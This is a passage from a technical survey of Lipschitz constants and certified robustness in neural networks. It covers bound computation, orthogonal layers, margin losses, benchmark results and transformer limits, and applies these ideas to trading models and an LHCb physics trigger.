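In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), Huang, Zhang and colleagues use this information to tighten the product bound. They delete the matrix rows and columns that belong to inactive neurons, then multiply the spectral norms of the reduced matrices. In the absolute-value network, the second neuron is inactive for inputs from 0.2 to 1, and deleting it reduces the product bound from 2 to 1. In a region that extends to both sides of zero, neither neuron is always inactive, so the bound remains 2. Huang and colleagues also trained networks to have more neurons with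 constant outputs, which let them delete over 45% of rows and columns.

*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the Jacobian's l-infinity norm while tracking how the Jacobian's entries depend on each other. Suppose an unstable neuron, whose slope d lies between 0 and 1, receives the same feature along two paths with weights 1 and −1. The feature's total effect is d − d = 0. Replacing each path's effect with its range gives [0, 1] and [−1, 0], which add up to [−1, 1]. The paper's method substitutes each layer's formula into the next before calculating a range, so the two effects cancel.

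Some expressions are not linear, such as an unknown slope multiplied by an unknown Jacobian entry. The method bounds these above and below with linear functions. If the final bound is too loose, the method can split the problem into one case where an unstable neuron is active and another where it is inactive, bound each case, and keep the larger bound. More splits give a tighter bound but take more time.

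On tiny networks, the results were comparable to exact constants, and the method could handle convolutional networks far too large for exact methods. It is less accurate over larger regions, because they make more neurons unstable. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, identify unstable neurons as the main source of error. They replace some of the most influential ones with linear functions, which need no approximation, and then retrain the network.

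### CLEVER: estimating the maximum from samples

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced CLEVER, a score that estimates how large a perturbation must be to change a prediction. The method samples batches of random inputs from a ball around the original input. It computes the norm of the gradient of the difference between two class scores at each sample and records the largest norm in each batch.

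Extreme-value theory describes how such maxima are distributed. CLEVER fits them with a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, and uses that limit to estimate the largest gradient norm in the ball. This estimate can be higher than any norm in the sample. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by the estimate. The method needs only gradients, so it works on large networks.

However, CLEVER's score isn't a certificate. The fitted endpoint may still be below the true maximum if the sample missed a steep region. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) gives an example in which the input is rounded before it enters a sensitive network. The output then changes only in jumps, and its gradient is zero everywhere else, so CLEVER samples only zero gradients and gives the model a high robustness score.

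A function with jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very steep ramp. Suppose a rounding function has ten steps per unit, each 0.1 high, with ramps 0.000001 wide. The ramps have a slope of 100,000 but cover only 0.001% of the input range, so a sample of 1,000 random points has a 99% chance of missing them all. Market data are often rounded this way, for example when an exchange records prices in whole ticks.

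### Is the product bound too loose to use?

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, quote seven earlier works that call the product bound loose, conservative or too large. They cite experiments in which it was too large by factors of 100 to more than 10²⁰. They agree that the bound is loose for networks trained without limiting it, but argue that training can make it much tighter.

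Part of their argument is that many different sets of weights compute the same function. Suppose one linear layer multiplies a feature by 10 and the next divides it by 10, while both leave a second feature unchanged. Together the layers leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product bound is 10. Training that penalises the product bound favours weights that avoid this unnecessary stretching. Kuang and colleagues prove that when linear layers together leave their input unchanged, the product bound is exact if and only if each layer stretches all directions equally.

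Rescaling the weights can tighten the product bound even after training. For a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the original product bound was 26.78. Kuang and colleagues searched for the best rescaling of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, which reduced the bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds without changing the network's output. ECLipsE, the global method on which ECLipsE-Gen-Local builds, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling achieved just over half of that improvement in about a tenth of the time, but for a model of this size, five minutes of computation after training is reasonable for a tighter global bound.

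No rescaling of the two-neuron absolute-value network brings its product bound below 2. Kuang and colleagues therefore also replace ReLU with a pair of functions, cos v and sin v. Their slopes, −sin v and cos v, have squares that always add up to 1, so the pair never erases a small change in v the way an inactive ReLU does.

Using both sin x and cos x also makes biases unnecessary. The functions sin(x) and sin(x + π) sum to zero, but a network that uses a bias to add them has a product bound of 2. If their sum is instead written as a weighted sum of cos x and sin x, both weights are zero, so the product bound is also zero.

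During training, the method minimises

loss + μK,

where K is the product bound and μ sets the strength of the penalty. Every 200 steps, it multiplies μ by K divided by the target bound, so the penalty grows while the bound is too large and weakens when it is below the target.

Kuang and colleagues trained digit classifiers with ten targets for the Lipschitz constant, between 10 and 100. They compared their method with four network designs that keep the constant below the target by construction, including Sandwich and Convex Potential Layers (CPL). The table gives the training loss for four of the targets.

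| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | Penalty with ReLU | Penalty with cos and sin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.30 × 10⁻³ | 5.48 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 21.5 | 9.85 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.39 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.97 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 46.4 | 8.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.28 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 | 2.09 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.93 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.40 × 10⁻⁹ |

The penalty with cosine and sine had the lowest loss at seven of the ten targets, and CPL had the lowest at the three strictest. With ReLU, the penalty beat Sandwich only at the three loosest targets. Much of the advantage therefore came from the new activation function.

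These differences in loss make the practical benefit look larger than it is, because the loss for a single confident prediction is roughly e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. At a target of 100, Sandwich's loss was 2.5 times the loss with cosine and sine, which corresponds to a margin of about 17.7 for Sandwich and 18.6 for cosine and sine. The certified radius with cosine and sine would be only 5% larger. Test accuracy was nearly the same for all methods and targets, between 98.05% and 98.79%. At the strictest target, the choice of method made more difference to the margin, which was about 5.7 for the ReLU penalty and 8.1 for CPL.

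In a second experiment, which tested looseness more directly, Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with a target bound of 1. They then searched for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. With cosine and sine activations, the largest ratios found were between 0.52 and 0.76, compared with product bounds of 0.97 to 0.99, so the product bound was at most 1.9 times the true constant. With ReLU and the same penalty, it was at most about four times the true constant. For the ordinarily trained image classifier that Tsuzuku and colleagues studied, the estimated factor was 39.9.

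The autoencoder with cosine and sine also reconstructed the training images with 12–24% less error than principal component analysis, a standard linear method, while the other networks did about as well or worse. However, the bound of 1 holds only in the norm that each network learned for measuring distances. The bound could be much larger in ordinary l2 distance, because the experiment did not limit how much the learned norm could differ from the l2 norm.

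## How are networks given a small Lipschitz constant, and what does it cost?

The simplest way to keep a network's Lipschitz constant small is to keep every layer's constant at 1 or below, because the product bound is then at most 1 at any depth. This limit alone does not restrict which classes a network can predict. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, point out that dividing all the scores of a classifier with constant L by L gives a classifier with constant 1 and the same decision boundary. But its margins are also divided by L, so its certified radii do not improve. The limit becomes a disadvantage when a network must have large margins as well as correct predictions.

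In the l2 norm, a weight matrix has a Lipschitz constant of 1 if its largest singular value is 1. Designers usually want all the singular values to be 1, which makes the matrix orthogonal (WᵀW = I), so it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. A matrix with singular values 1 and 0.5 halves differences in one direction. Ten such layers can shrink the difference between two classes to about a thousandth, and the margin shrinks with it.

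Brau and colleagues sort the methods by whether they impose the Lipschitz constraint in the loss, in the formula for the weights or in the optimiser.

### A penalty in the loss

Parseval networks, a design from 2017, add a penalty to the training loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖².

The norm here is the Frobenius norm, and the penalty is zero only when the matrix is orthogonal. If β and the step size are both 1/2, one step of gradient descent on the penalty alone replaces W with

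W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This changes each singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999.

In practice, training also minimizes the classification loss, so the matrices end up only close to orthogonal. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 1.02, the product bound is 1.22. A certificate must then be based on the bound computed after training rather than on an assumed constant of 1.

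### A formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix

A parameterisation trains a free matrix θ and computes the weights from it with a formula that can only produce allowed matrices. The Cayley transform works as follows:

1. Compute A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that Aᵀ = −A.
2. Compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ and use it as the layer's weight matrix.
3. Update θ by ordinary gradient descent, applying the chain rule through both formulas.

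To check that W is orthogonal, note that Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), because transposing A changes its sign. Therefore

WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

since I + A and I − A can change places. For example, if A has rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0), then W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by 53 degrees. The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns any skew-symmetric matrix into an orthogonal one.

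The Cayley transform requires a matrix inversion for every layer at every training step. After training, engineers can compute W once and store it. Convolutional layers also need a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution whose edges wrap around into a separate small matrix multiplication at each frequency. The Cayley transform then applies to each of these matrices.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a formula that takes less computation:

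W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

Here V is a matrix with unconstrained entries and fewer columns than rows. The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by V's columns, and subtracting this projection twice reflects the vector. The matrix to invert, VᵀV, has only as many rows and columns as V has columns. The formula is exact, whereas some earlier designs cut off the exponential series after a few terms, so their Lipschitz constant could exceed 1. Lai and colleagues call their network BRONet.

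### Steps that stay among the orthogonal matrices

The third approach changes the optimiser. The network starts with orthogonal weight matrices, and every update keeps them orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses this method to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to it. The basic update computes S = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2, which is the part of the gradient that rotates X instead of stretching it. It then replaces X with

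X · exp(−ηS),

where η is the learning rate. Since S is skew-symmetric, the exponential is orthogonal, and so is the new matrix.

Suppose X is the identity matrix, G has rows (−0.4, 1.0) and (−0.6, 0.2), and η is 0.1. An ordinary gradient step gives a matrix with a spectral norm of 1.05. In the update above, S has rows (0, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0), and the result is instead a rotation by 0.08 radians, which has a spectral norm of exactly 1.

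Computing a matrix exponential takes a long time, but the steps in large networks are small, so a few terms of the series are enough. For the smallest steps, LipNeXt uses only I + A + A²/2, where A is now the update −ηS. Each of these steps stretches the matrix by at most about two parts in ten million. Over ten thousand steps, the stretching could still reach 0.2% per matrix, so the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

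LipNeXt also avoids convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and perhaps change its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels by one pixel in each direction, and it applies orthogonal matrices before and after the shift.

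### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins close to zero, so the loss must reward larger ones. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, does this poorly. For two classes and margin m, which is negative if the prediction is wrong, it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An ordinary network can reduce this loss by scaling up its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network cannot, so its margins stay small. At small margins, the gradient of the loss with respect to m is almost as large for examples that already have a sufficient margin as for those that do not.

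One remedy subtracts an offset c from the correct class's score and divides all scores by a temperature t. For two classes, the loss becomes

t · log(1 + e^((c − m)/t)).

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) sets both c and t to 0.25 for a target radius of 0.141, which requires a margin of 0.20. The table shows how much each loss falls per unit of extra margin.

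| Margin | Cross-entropy | With offset and temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The second loss concentrates on examples near or below the required margin.

In their logit annealing loss, Lai and colleagues also multiply the loss by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct class after the offset. With β = 2, this reduces the loss on an example with p = 0.9 to 1% of its value. They reason that a small Lipschitz constant makes it impossible to enlarge every margin at once, so training should stop enlarging the margins of examples that are already safe. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this loss gave a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.258 for cross-entropy and 0.275 for a loss that rewards every margin without limit.

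On CIFAR-10, a similar dataset with ten classes, the new loss raised the smaller BRONet's certified robust accuracy from 68.9% to 69.7% at a radius of 0.14 but lowered it from 42.7% to 40.7% at a radius of 0.42.

### Accuracy on images

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10 for l2 perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The radii are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, rounded to two decimals. A perturbation of the smallest radius, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each value by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. "Generated" means that the training data included artificial images from a diffusion model.

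| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

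LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher than that of a BRONet of nearly equal size. Even the best model's certified accuracy at the smallest radius is 11 points below its clean accuracy.

The drawbacks are much greater on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. LiResNet is an earlier design that penalises an estimate of its Lipschitz constant.

| Model | Parameters | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified |
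|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | 0.14 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet, generated | 86 million | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The two LipNeXt rows show the trade-off, since training for a radius of 1 instead of 0.14 lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. At a radius of 1, LipNeXt gains eight points over LiResNet, but its network is about 40 times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new design. At a radius of 0.14, training on generated images brings a BRONet within half a point of LipNeXt with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

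Randomised smoothing still certifies more on ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certified 41.2% at a smaller radius of 0.14, although each smoothing certificate took far longer to compute.

Adversarial training gives no certificates, so researchers measure the trained model's robustness by attacking it. *LiST* (2026) explains that accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because the attack may miss harmful perturbations. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because some uncertified predictions are robust too.

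Brau and colleagues report that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 is 74%, for a model trained on 300 million generated images, but they do not give the norm or radius of the attack. The usual test on this dataset lets every pixel value change by up to 8/255, which can add up to an l2 distance of 1.74, about 12 times the smallest radius in the CIFAR-10 table. If the 74% refers to that test, adversarially trained models resist known attacks far larger than the perturbations against which 1-Lipschitz networks can be certified. But according to a scaling law that Brau and colleagues cite, adversarial training plateaus at about 90%, and reaching that would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the 74% model.

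### Can 1-Lipschitz networks represent the right functions?

Certified accuracy may be low because the constraints prevent networks from computing good classifiers. Plain ReLU networks do have this problem. For example, the two-neuron network that computes |x| has weight matrices with spectral norm √2. Dividing both by √2 makes every layer 1-Lipschitz, but the network then computes |x|/2. No plain ReLU network with such layers can compute |x| exactly, because an inactive neuron loses part of the signal.

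GroupSort, a different activation function, sorts its inputs in small groups and so loses nothing. With groups of two:

- The first layer turns x into (x, −x)/√2.
- Sorting turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
- The last layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

A residual layer, which adds a correction to its input, can do the same with ReLU, since x + 2 · ReLU(−x) = |x|. LipNeXt directly takes the absolute value of some of its channels.

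Brau and colleagues describe a proof that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, but it applies to the l-infinity norm, and extending it to l2 is not straightforward. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output on a bounded, closed region. This covers a buy-or-sell classifier, which needs only one output, but it is not known whether the result extends to several outputs. The theorem also sets no limit on network size and does not show that training will find the right weights.

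Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of activation function can severely limit the l-infinity radius that a 1-Lipschitz network can certify. Suppose d features are each 0 or 1, and the correct class is "yes" if at least one of them is 1. The largest feature is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and it is a 1-Lipschitz function in the l-infinity norm, so a classifier based on it can certify a radius of 1/2 for every input. But a weighted sum is 1-Lipschitz in this norm only if its absolute weights add up to at most 1, so at least one feature must have a weight of at most 1/d. They prove that extra layers do not help if the network applies its activation function to each number separately. On some datasets of this kind, such a network can certify a radius of at most 1/(2d), which is about 0.008 for a window of 60 returns.

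Sorting avoids the limit, but networks that sort only pairs need depth proportional to d for some of these functions. A network whose neurons compute l-infinity distances needs only two layers. This result matters if every market feature can be wrong by a similar amount at once. It cannot explain the low l2 accuracies in the tables, because it concerns a different norm.

Another limitation of piecewise-linear networks is that they can only approximate the distance to a curved decision boundary, and the certificate is largest when the score equals that distance. A closer approximation takes more linear pieces, and therefore a larger network. Murari and colleagues' theorem implies that their networks, which are piecewise linear, can approximate the distance as closely as desired if they are large enough.

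Prach and Lampert tested whether 1-Lipschitz networks are expressive enough. Their networks could fit the training images robustly, and could also learn to classify new images well when robustness was not required. They failed only when they had to classify new images robustly. This suggests that a lack of expressiveness is not the main problem on these datasets.

### Shortage of data

Robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for a simple model of the data in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), and their result holds for any training algorithm. Prach and Lampert give a more extreme example. Each input has many large features, equal to 1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An unknown rule determines the class from the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches the class.

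An ordinary classifier can use the tiny feature alone and always be right. A small perturbation can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule for the large ones. With 16 large features there are 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 training examples cover at most about 1.5% of them. If the rule is completely random, the classifier can only guess on the rest, and its average robust accuracy is below 51%. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but no algorithm can find it from so few examples.

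Real images have a milder form of this problem. Prach and Lampert found directions in CIFAR-10 images that account for only a tiny part of the variation but allow accurate classification. A robust classifier cannot rely on them. Market data may well contain similar features, such as price differences that help predict the next move but are smaller than the bid-ask bounce.

According to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert measured a gain of about 5% in certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for each doubling of the training set. Generated images have helped much less. Adding four million of them to the 50,000 real ones makes the training set 81 times as large, which is 6.3 doublings. At the measured rate, the gain would be about 32 points, but BRONet gained 7.7 at the smallest radius. Either the model learns less from generated images than from real ones, or the gain per doubling shrinks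 as the dataset grows.

The LipNeXt results also suggest that the amount of training data matters. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, quadrupling the network's size raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, which has many more images, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

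*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) gives a further explanation, which is that no classifier can be both correct and robust on all inputs where different classes lie close together. In one test, a small network had a certified robust accuracy of 84.2%, within about 1.5 points of the calculated maximum. This limit is probably not the main one for photographs, since people recognise them reliably despite small changes. It is likely to matter more for short-term price forecasts, where nearly identical inputs are often followed by opposite price moves.

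### Parameters needed for a smooth fit

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting training data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as merely fitting it, where d is the number of features. Their theorem assumes noisy labels, weights that are not extremely large, and data that satisfies isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the data. Normally distributed data has this property.

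The argument compares two quantities. Under isoperimetry, a given function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy labels with a probability of roughly e^(−nd/L²), if the inputs have a typical length of 1. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions. For at least one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², so

L ≥ √(nd/p),

apart from constants and logarithms. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 150 million, so a network would need roughly that many parameters to fit noisy labels with a constant near 1. Real images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the true requirement may be much lower.

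Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the assumption about the data's distribution. For any bounded data, they obtained a weaker bound that grows as √(n/p). They also found that in the worst case the constant must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), however many parameters the network has. This is because many points in a bounded region must lie close together, and noise can give close neighbours different labels. With 3,072 features this limit is negligible, but with four features and a million examples, n^(1/d) is about 32. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), later work extended the law from squared error to common classification losses.

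These laws apply only to models that fit the noise in their training labels. A trading model should not do that, because most of the variation in short-term returns is unpredictable. The laws are therefore a reason to stop a smooth model from fitting every label, not proof that a useful trading model needs a huge network.

### Attention

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. Their central operation, dot-product attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights are the softmax of the dot products between tokens. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that this operation has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

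A sequence of three numbers, x, c and −c, shows why. The weights for the first token are proportional to e^(x²), e^(xc) and e^(−xc). At x = 0 the weights are equal, the average is zero, and its derivative with respect to x is (1 + 2c²)/3, which is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. The further apart the other two tokens are, the faster a small change in x shifts the weight from one of them to the other.

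The problem comes from the dot products, which multiply one part of the input by another, rather than from the softmax. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) confirmed in tests on image transformers that the softmax's constant stays below 1/2.

Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite. If no token exceeds B in absolute value, the derivative in the example is still (1 + 2B²)/3 at c = B, so doubling the allowed range roughly quadruples the constant. Kim and colleagues instead replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, distant tokens then receive almost no weight, and the derivative is 1.42 for c = 1 and almost exactly 1 for c = 10 or 100. Their bound for the full operation is finite for all inputs but grows with sequence length N, in proportion to log N in the l-infinity norm and √N log N in the l2 norm.

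Besides attention, layer normalisation and residual connections also make it hard to give a transformer a small Lipschitz constant. Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, divides each token by the standard deviation of its entries. Brau and colleagues note that its sensitivity grows without limit as that standard deviation approaches zero. Residual connections add each block's output to its input. If the block has a constant of 1, the sum can have a constant of 2, and 12 such layers in sequence can have a constant of 4,096.

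Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed all three parts in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed layer normalisation, divided the dot products by a larger number and replaced each sum with a weighted average of the block's input and output. They also limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. Their bounds apply to changes in the vectors that represent the tokens, measured by the largest root-mean-square change in any one token.

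A small model trained on Shakespeare's text had a Lipschitz bound below 2 and predicted the next token correctly 60% of the time. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 was right 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model's accuracy, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the limit on the weights, which raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴.

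Such a bound is useless for certification, but the model's real sensitivity may be far lower. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. For now, a trading model that needs a certificate is therefore better built without standard attention.

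### A small network for particle physics

Kitouni and colleagues built a network for LHCb, an experiment at CERN's particle accelerator. Its detectors produce far more data than can be stored, so software must choose which collisions to keep. The network looks for particles that contain a heavy quark and travel about a centimetre before decaying. This task is closer to trading than image classification is, because the network receives only four features, all measured with error, and must decide in real time.

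The network has three layers of 20 neurons and uses GroupSort activations. Its Lipschitz constraint uses the l1 norm of the input, which limits the partial derivative for each feature separately. To keep the Lipschitz constant of a network with k weight matrices at or below L, training scales down any matrix column whose entries have absolute values that sum to more than L^(1/k). LHCb uses L = 2.

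Rescaling a feature changes the maximum rate at which the output can change with it. Dividing a feature by 4 before it enters the network cuts that maximum to a quarter. In a trading model, rescaling could be used to allow for bid-ask bounce, which shifts the standardised one-second return by 1.22 and the standardised five-minute return by 0.14. Dividing the standardised one-second return by 8.7 would give a single bounce the same maximum effect through either feature.

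The physicists also wanted the score to rise with a particle's momentum and with its distance from the collision. Since every partial derivative of g lies between −L and L, they added L times each of these features to the output:

f(x) = g(x) + L · (sum of the chosen features).

The derivatives for the chosen features now lie between 0 and 2L, so the score never falls when one of them rises. The change also doubles the largest possible sensitivity to those features, from 2 to 4 in the LHCb network. An order-flow model could use the same method if its designers were sure that, other things being equal, a higher order imbalance should never lower the forecast.

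The constraints reduced accuracy only slightly. An unconstrained network kept a few percent more of the heavy particles overall, partly by rejecting those that had travelled furthest, which physicists most want to study. Boosted trees with the same rising response had a jagged decision boundary, so small changes in momentum could cause sudden changes in the share of particles kept. The Lipschitz network had a smooth boundary and ran four times as fast as the boosted trees that LHCb had planned to use. LHCb chose the network as the main selection algorithm for its third period of data collection.

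The loss of accuracy may not be as small for market forecasts. LHCb trains on simulated collisions, where the correct class is known and a few features separate the classes well. Price forecasts are much less accurate to begin with, and much of their accuracy may depend on small input differences that a robust model has to ignore.

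## What does a bounded Lipschitz constant not guarantee?

A model can satisfy a tight Lipschitz bound and still give wrong forecasts, trade erratically or fail when the market changes. The software that computes the bound can also be wrong.

### Stability without correctness

A function that always returns the same number has a Lipschitz constant of 0, the best possible value, but is useless for prediction. The linear model that learned a false reversal from bid-ask bounce has a constant of only 0.37, so an error of 1 bp in the last return can move its forecast by at most 0.37 bp. However, the reversal it forecasts does not exist in the efficient price.

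Brau and colleagues point out that a certificate for a confidently wrong prediction guarantees only that nearby inputs get the same wrong prediction. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a two-class network on a particle-physics dataset with 28 features. In exact arithmetic, 82.9% of its predictions qualified for a certificate at a radius of 0.1, but only 62.7% were both certified and correct. The network was wrong on 28.1% of inputs, and about 72% of those mistakes had a valid certificate.

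Certified robust accuracy avoids this problem by counting only correct predictions, but a useless model can still score well on it. In one of the order-book tests described earlier, about 47% of cases were "stationary", so a classifier that always predicted "stationary" would have a certified robust accuracy of about 47% at every radius. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) reports a milder case with photographs of faces. At high noise levels, a smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 45%, but most of its certificates were for faces that were not smiling. Reporting certified accuracy separately for each class reveals this kind of imbalance.

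Certified robustness also depends on the random seed used in training. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found that it varies much more than accuracy when only the seed changes. The variation was larger than most of the improvements reported for published methods, and seeds that did well on one test set did not always do well on a second. A trading firm should therefore train several copies with different seeds, choose among them using data from one period, and compare them again on data from a later period.

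### Constants that are small or large for no good reason

Dividing every score by 100 makes a classifier's Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller, but the margin shrinks by the same factor, so the certified radius doesn't change. Similarly, a return forecast in percent has a constant 100 times smaller than the same forecast in basis points.

Two networks may not be comparable even if both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) notes that multiplying the scores by a number inside the training loss is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz constant. The remedy is to report certified radii in the units of the input or, for a forecast, the largest output change in the units of the decision.

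A small Lipschitz constant can make a model's probabilities too cautious. Suppose the true chance of a price rise is 90% at one input and 10% at another input 0.1 away. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), are 2.2 and −2.2, so a model that outputs log-odds needs a constant of at least 44 to get both right. With a constant of 1, the log-odds can differ by at most 0.1, and the best symmetric fit is 51.2% and 48.8%, so a trader who sized positions by these probabilities would hardly trade.

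*LiST* adjusts the constant during training to correct this. After each pass through the data, it finds the number T such that dividing the scores by T makes the probabilities match observed frequencies on held-out data. It then divides the allowed Lipschitz constant by T. In one experiment, the probabilities were most accurate with a constant of about 32. Rescaling the scores of a finished 1-Lipschitz network also improved its probabilities, but that network was much less accurate.

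A large Lipschitz constant does not mean that a model is fragile. Suppose a model's score equals the last return, measured in standard deviations, except that the score has a slope of 1,000 between 40 and 41 standard deviations. The model signals "buy" when the score is positive. At a return of 0.5, the signal cannot change unless the return falls by at least 0.5, but a certificate based on the global constant of 1,000 guarantees the signal only for changes smaller than 0.0005.

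One remedy is a local bound. Another is to clip the feature, so that the model treats every return above 10 standard deviations as 10. Clipping never moves two inputs further apart, and the model no longer reaches the steep part, so the constant for all inputs falls to 1. Clipping also protects against a misplaced decimal point, which could otherwise push a return past 40. But the model can no longer distinguish a real move of 10 standard deviations from one of 20.

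*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states that certificates are sound but not complete, so a prediction without one may still be robust. An attack can show that some of these predictions are not robust. For a small network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs, Murray certified 46.1% of predictions at a radius of 0.141, and attacks changed at least 33.4%. The other 20.5% remain undecided.

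### Inputs outside the region

The function f(x) = 10 · max(0, x − 2) is zero for every x up to 2, so its local Lipschitz constant within a distance of 1 from x = 0 is 0, but f(3) = 10. If x is a standardised trading volume, a bound computed for a quiet morning does not apply when volume jumps after a news report.

Software can check at each prediction that the input is inside the region. The check must allow for measurement error, because the inequality holds only if both the received input and the true one are inside. With a region of radius 1 and errors of up to 0.2, only received inputs within 0.8 of the centre pass. Outside that range, the software can compute a new local bound or use the global constant, which is 10 here.

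For some kinds of error, the direction matters too, but a norm gives the same distance in both directions between the true and received inputs. Suppose a data feed sometimes misses new orders, so that the received book lacks orders that are in the true one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* explains that the certificate must cover the reverse of this error, which is adding orders to the received book. A certificate for removing orders from the received book would be of no use.

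### From a smooth score to a decision

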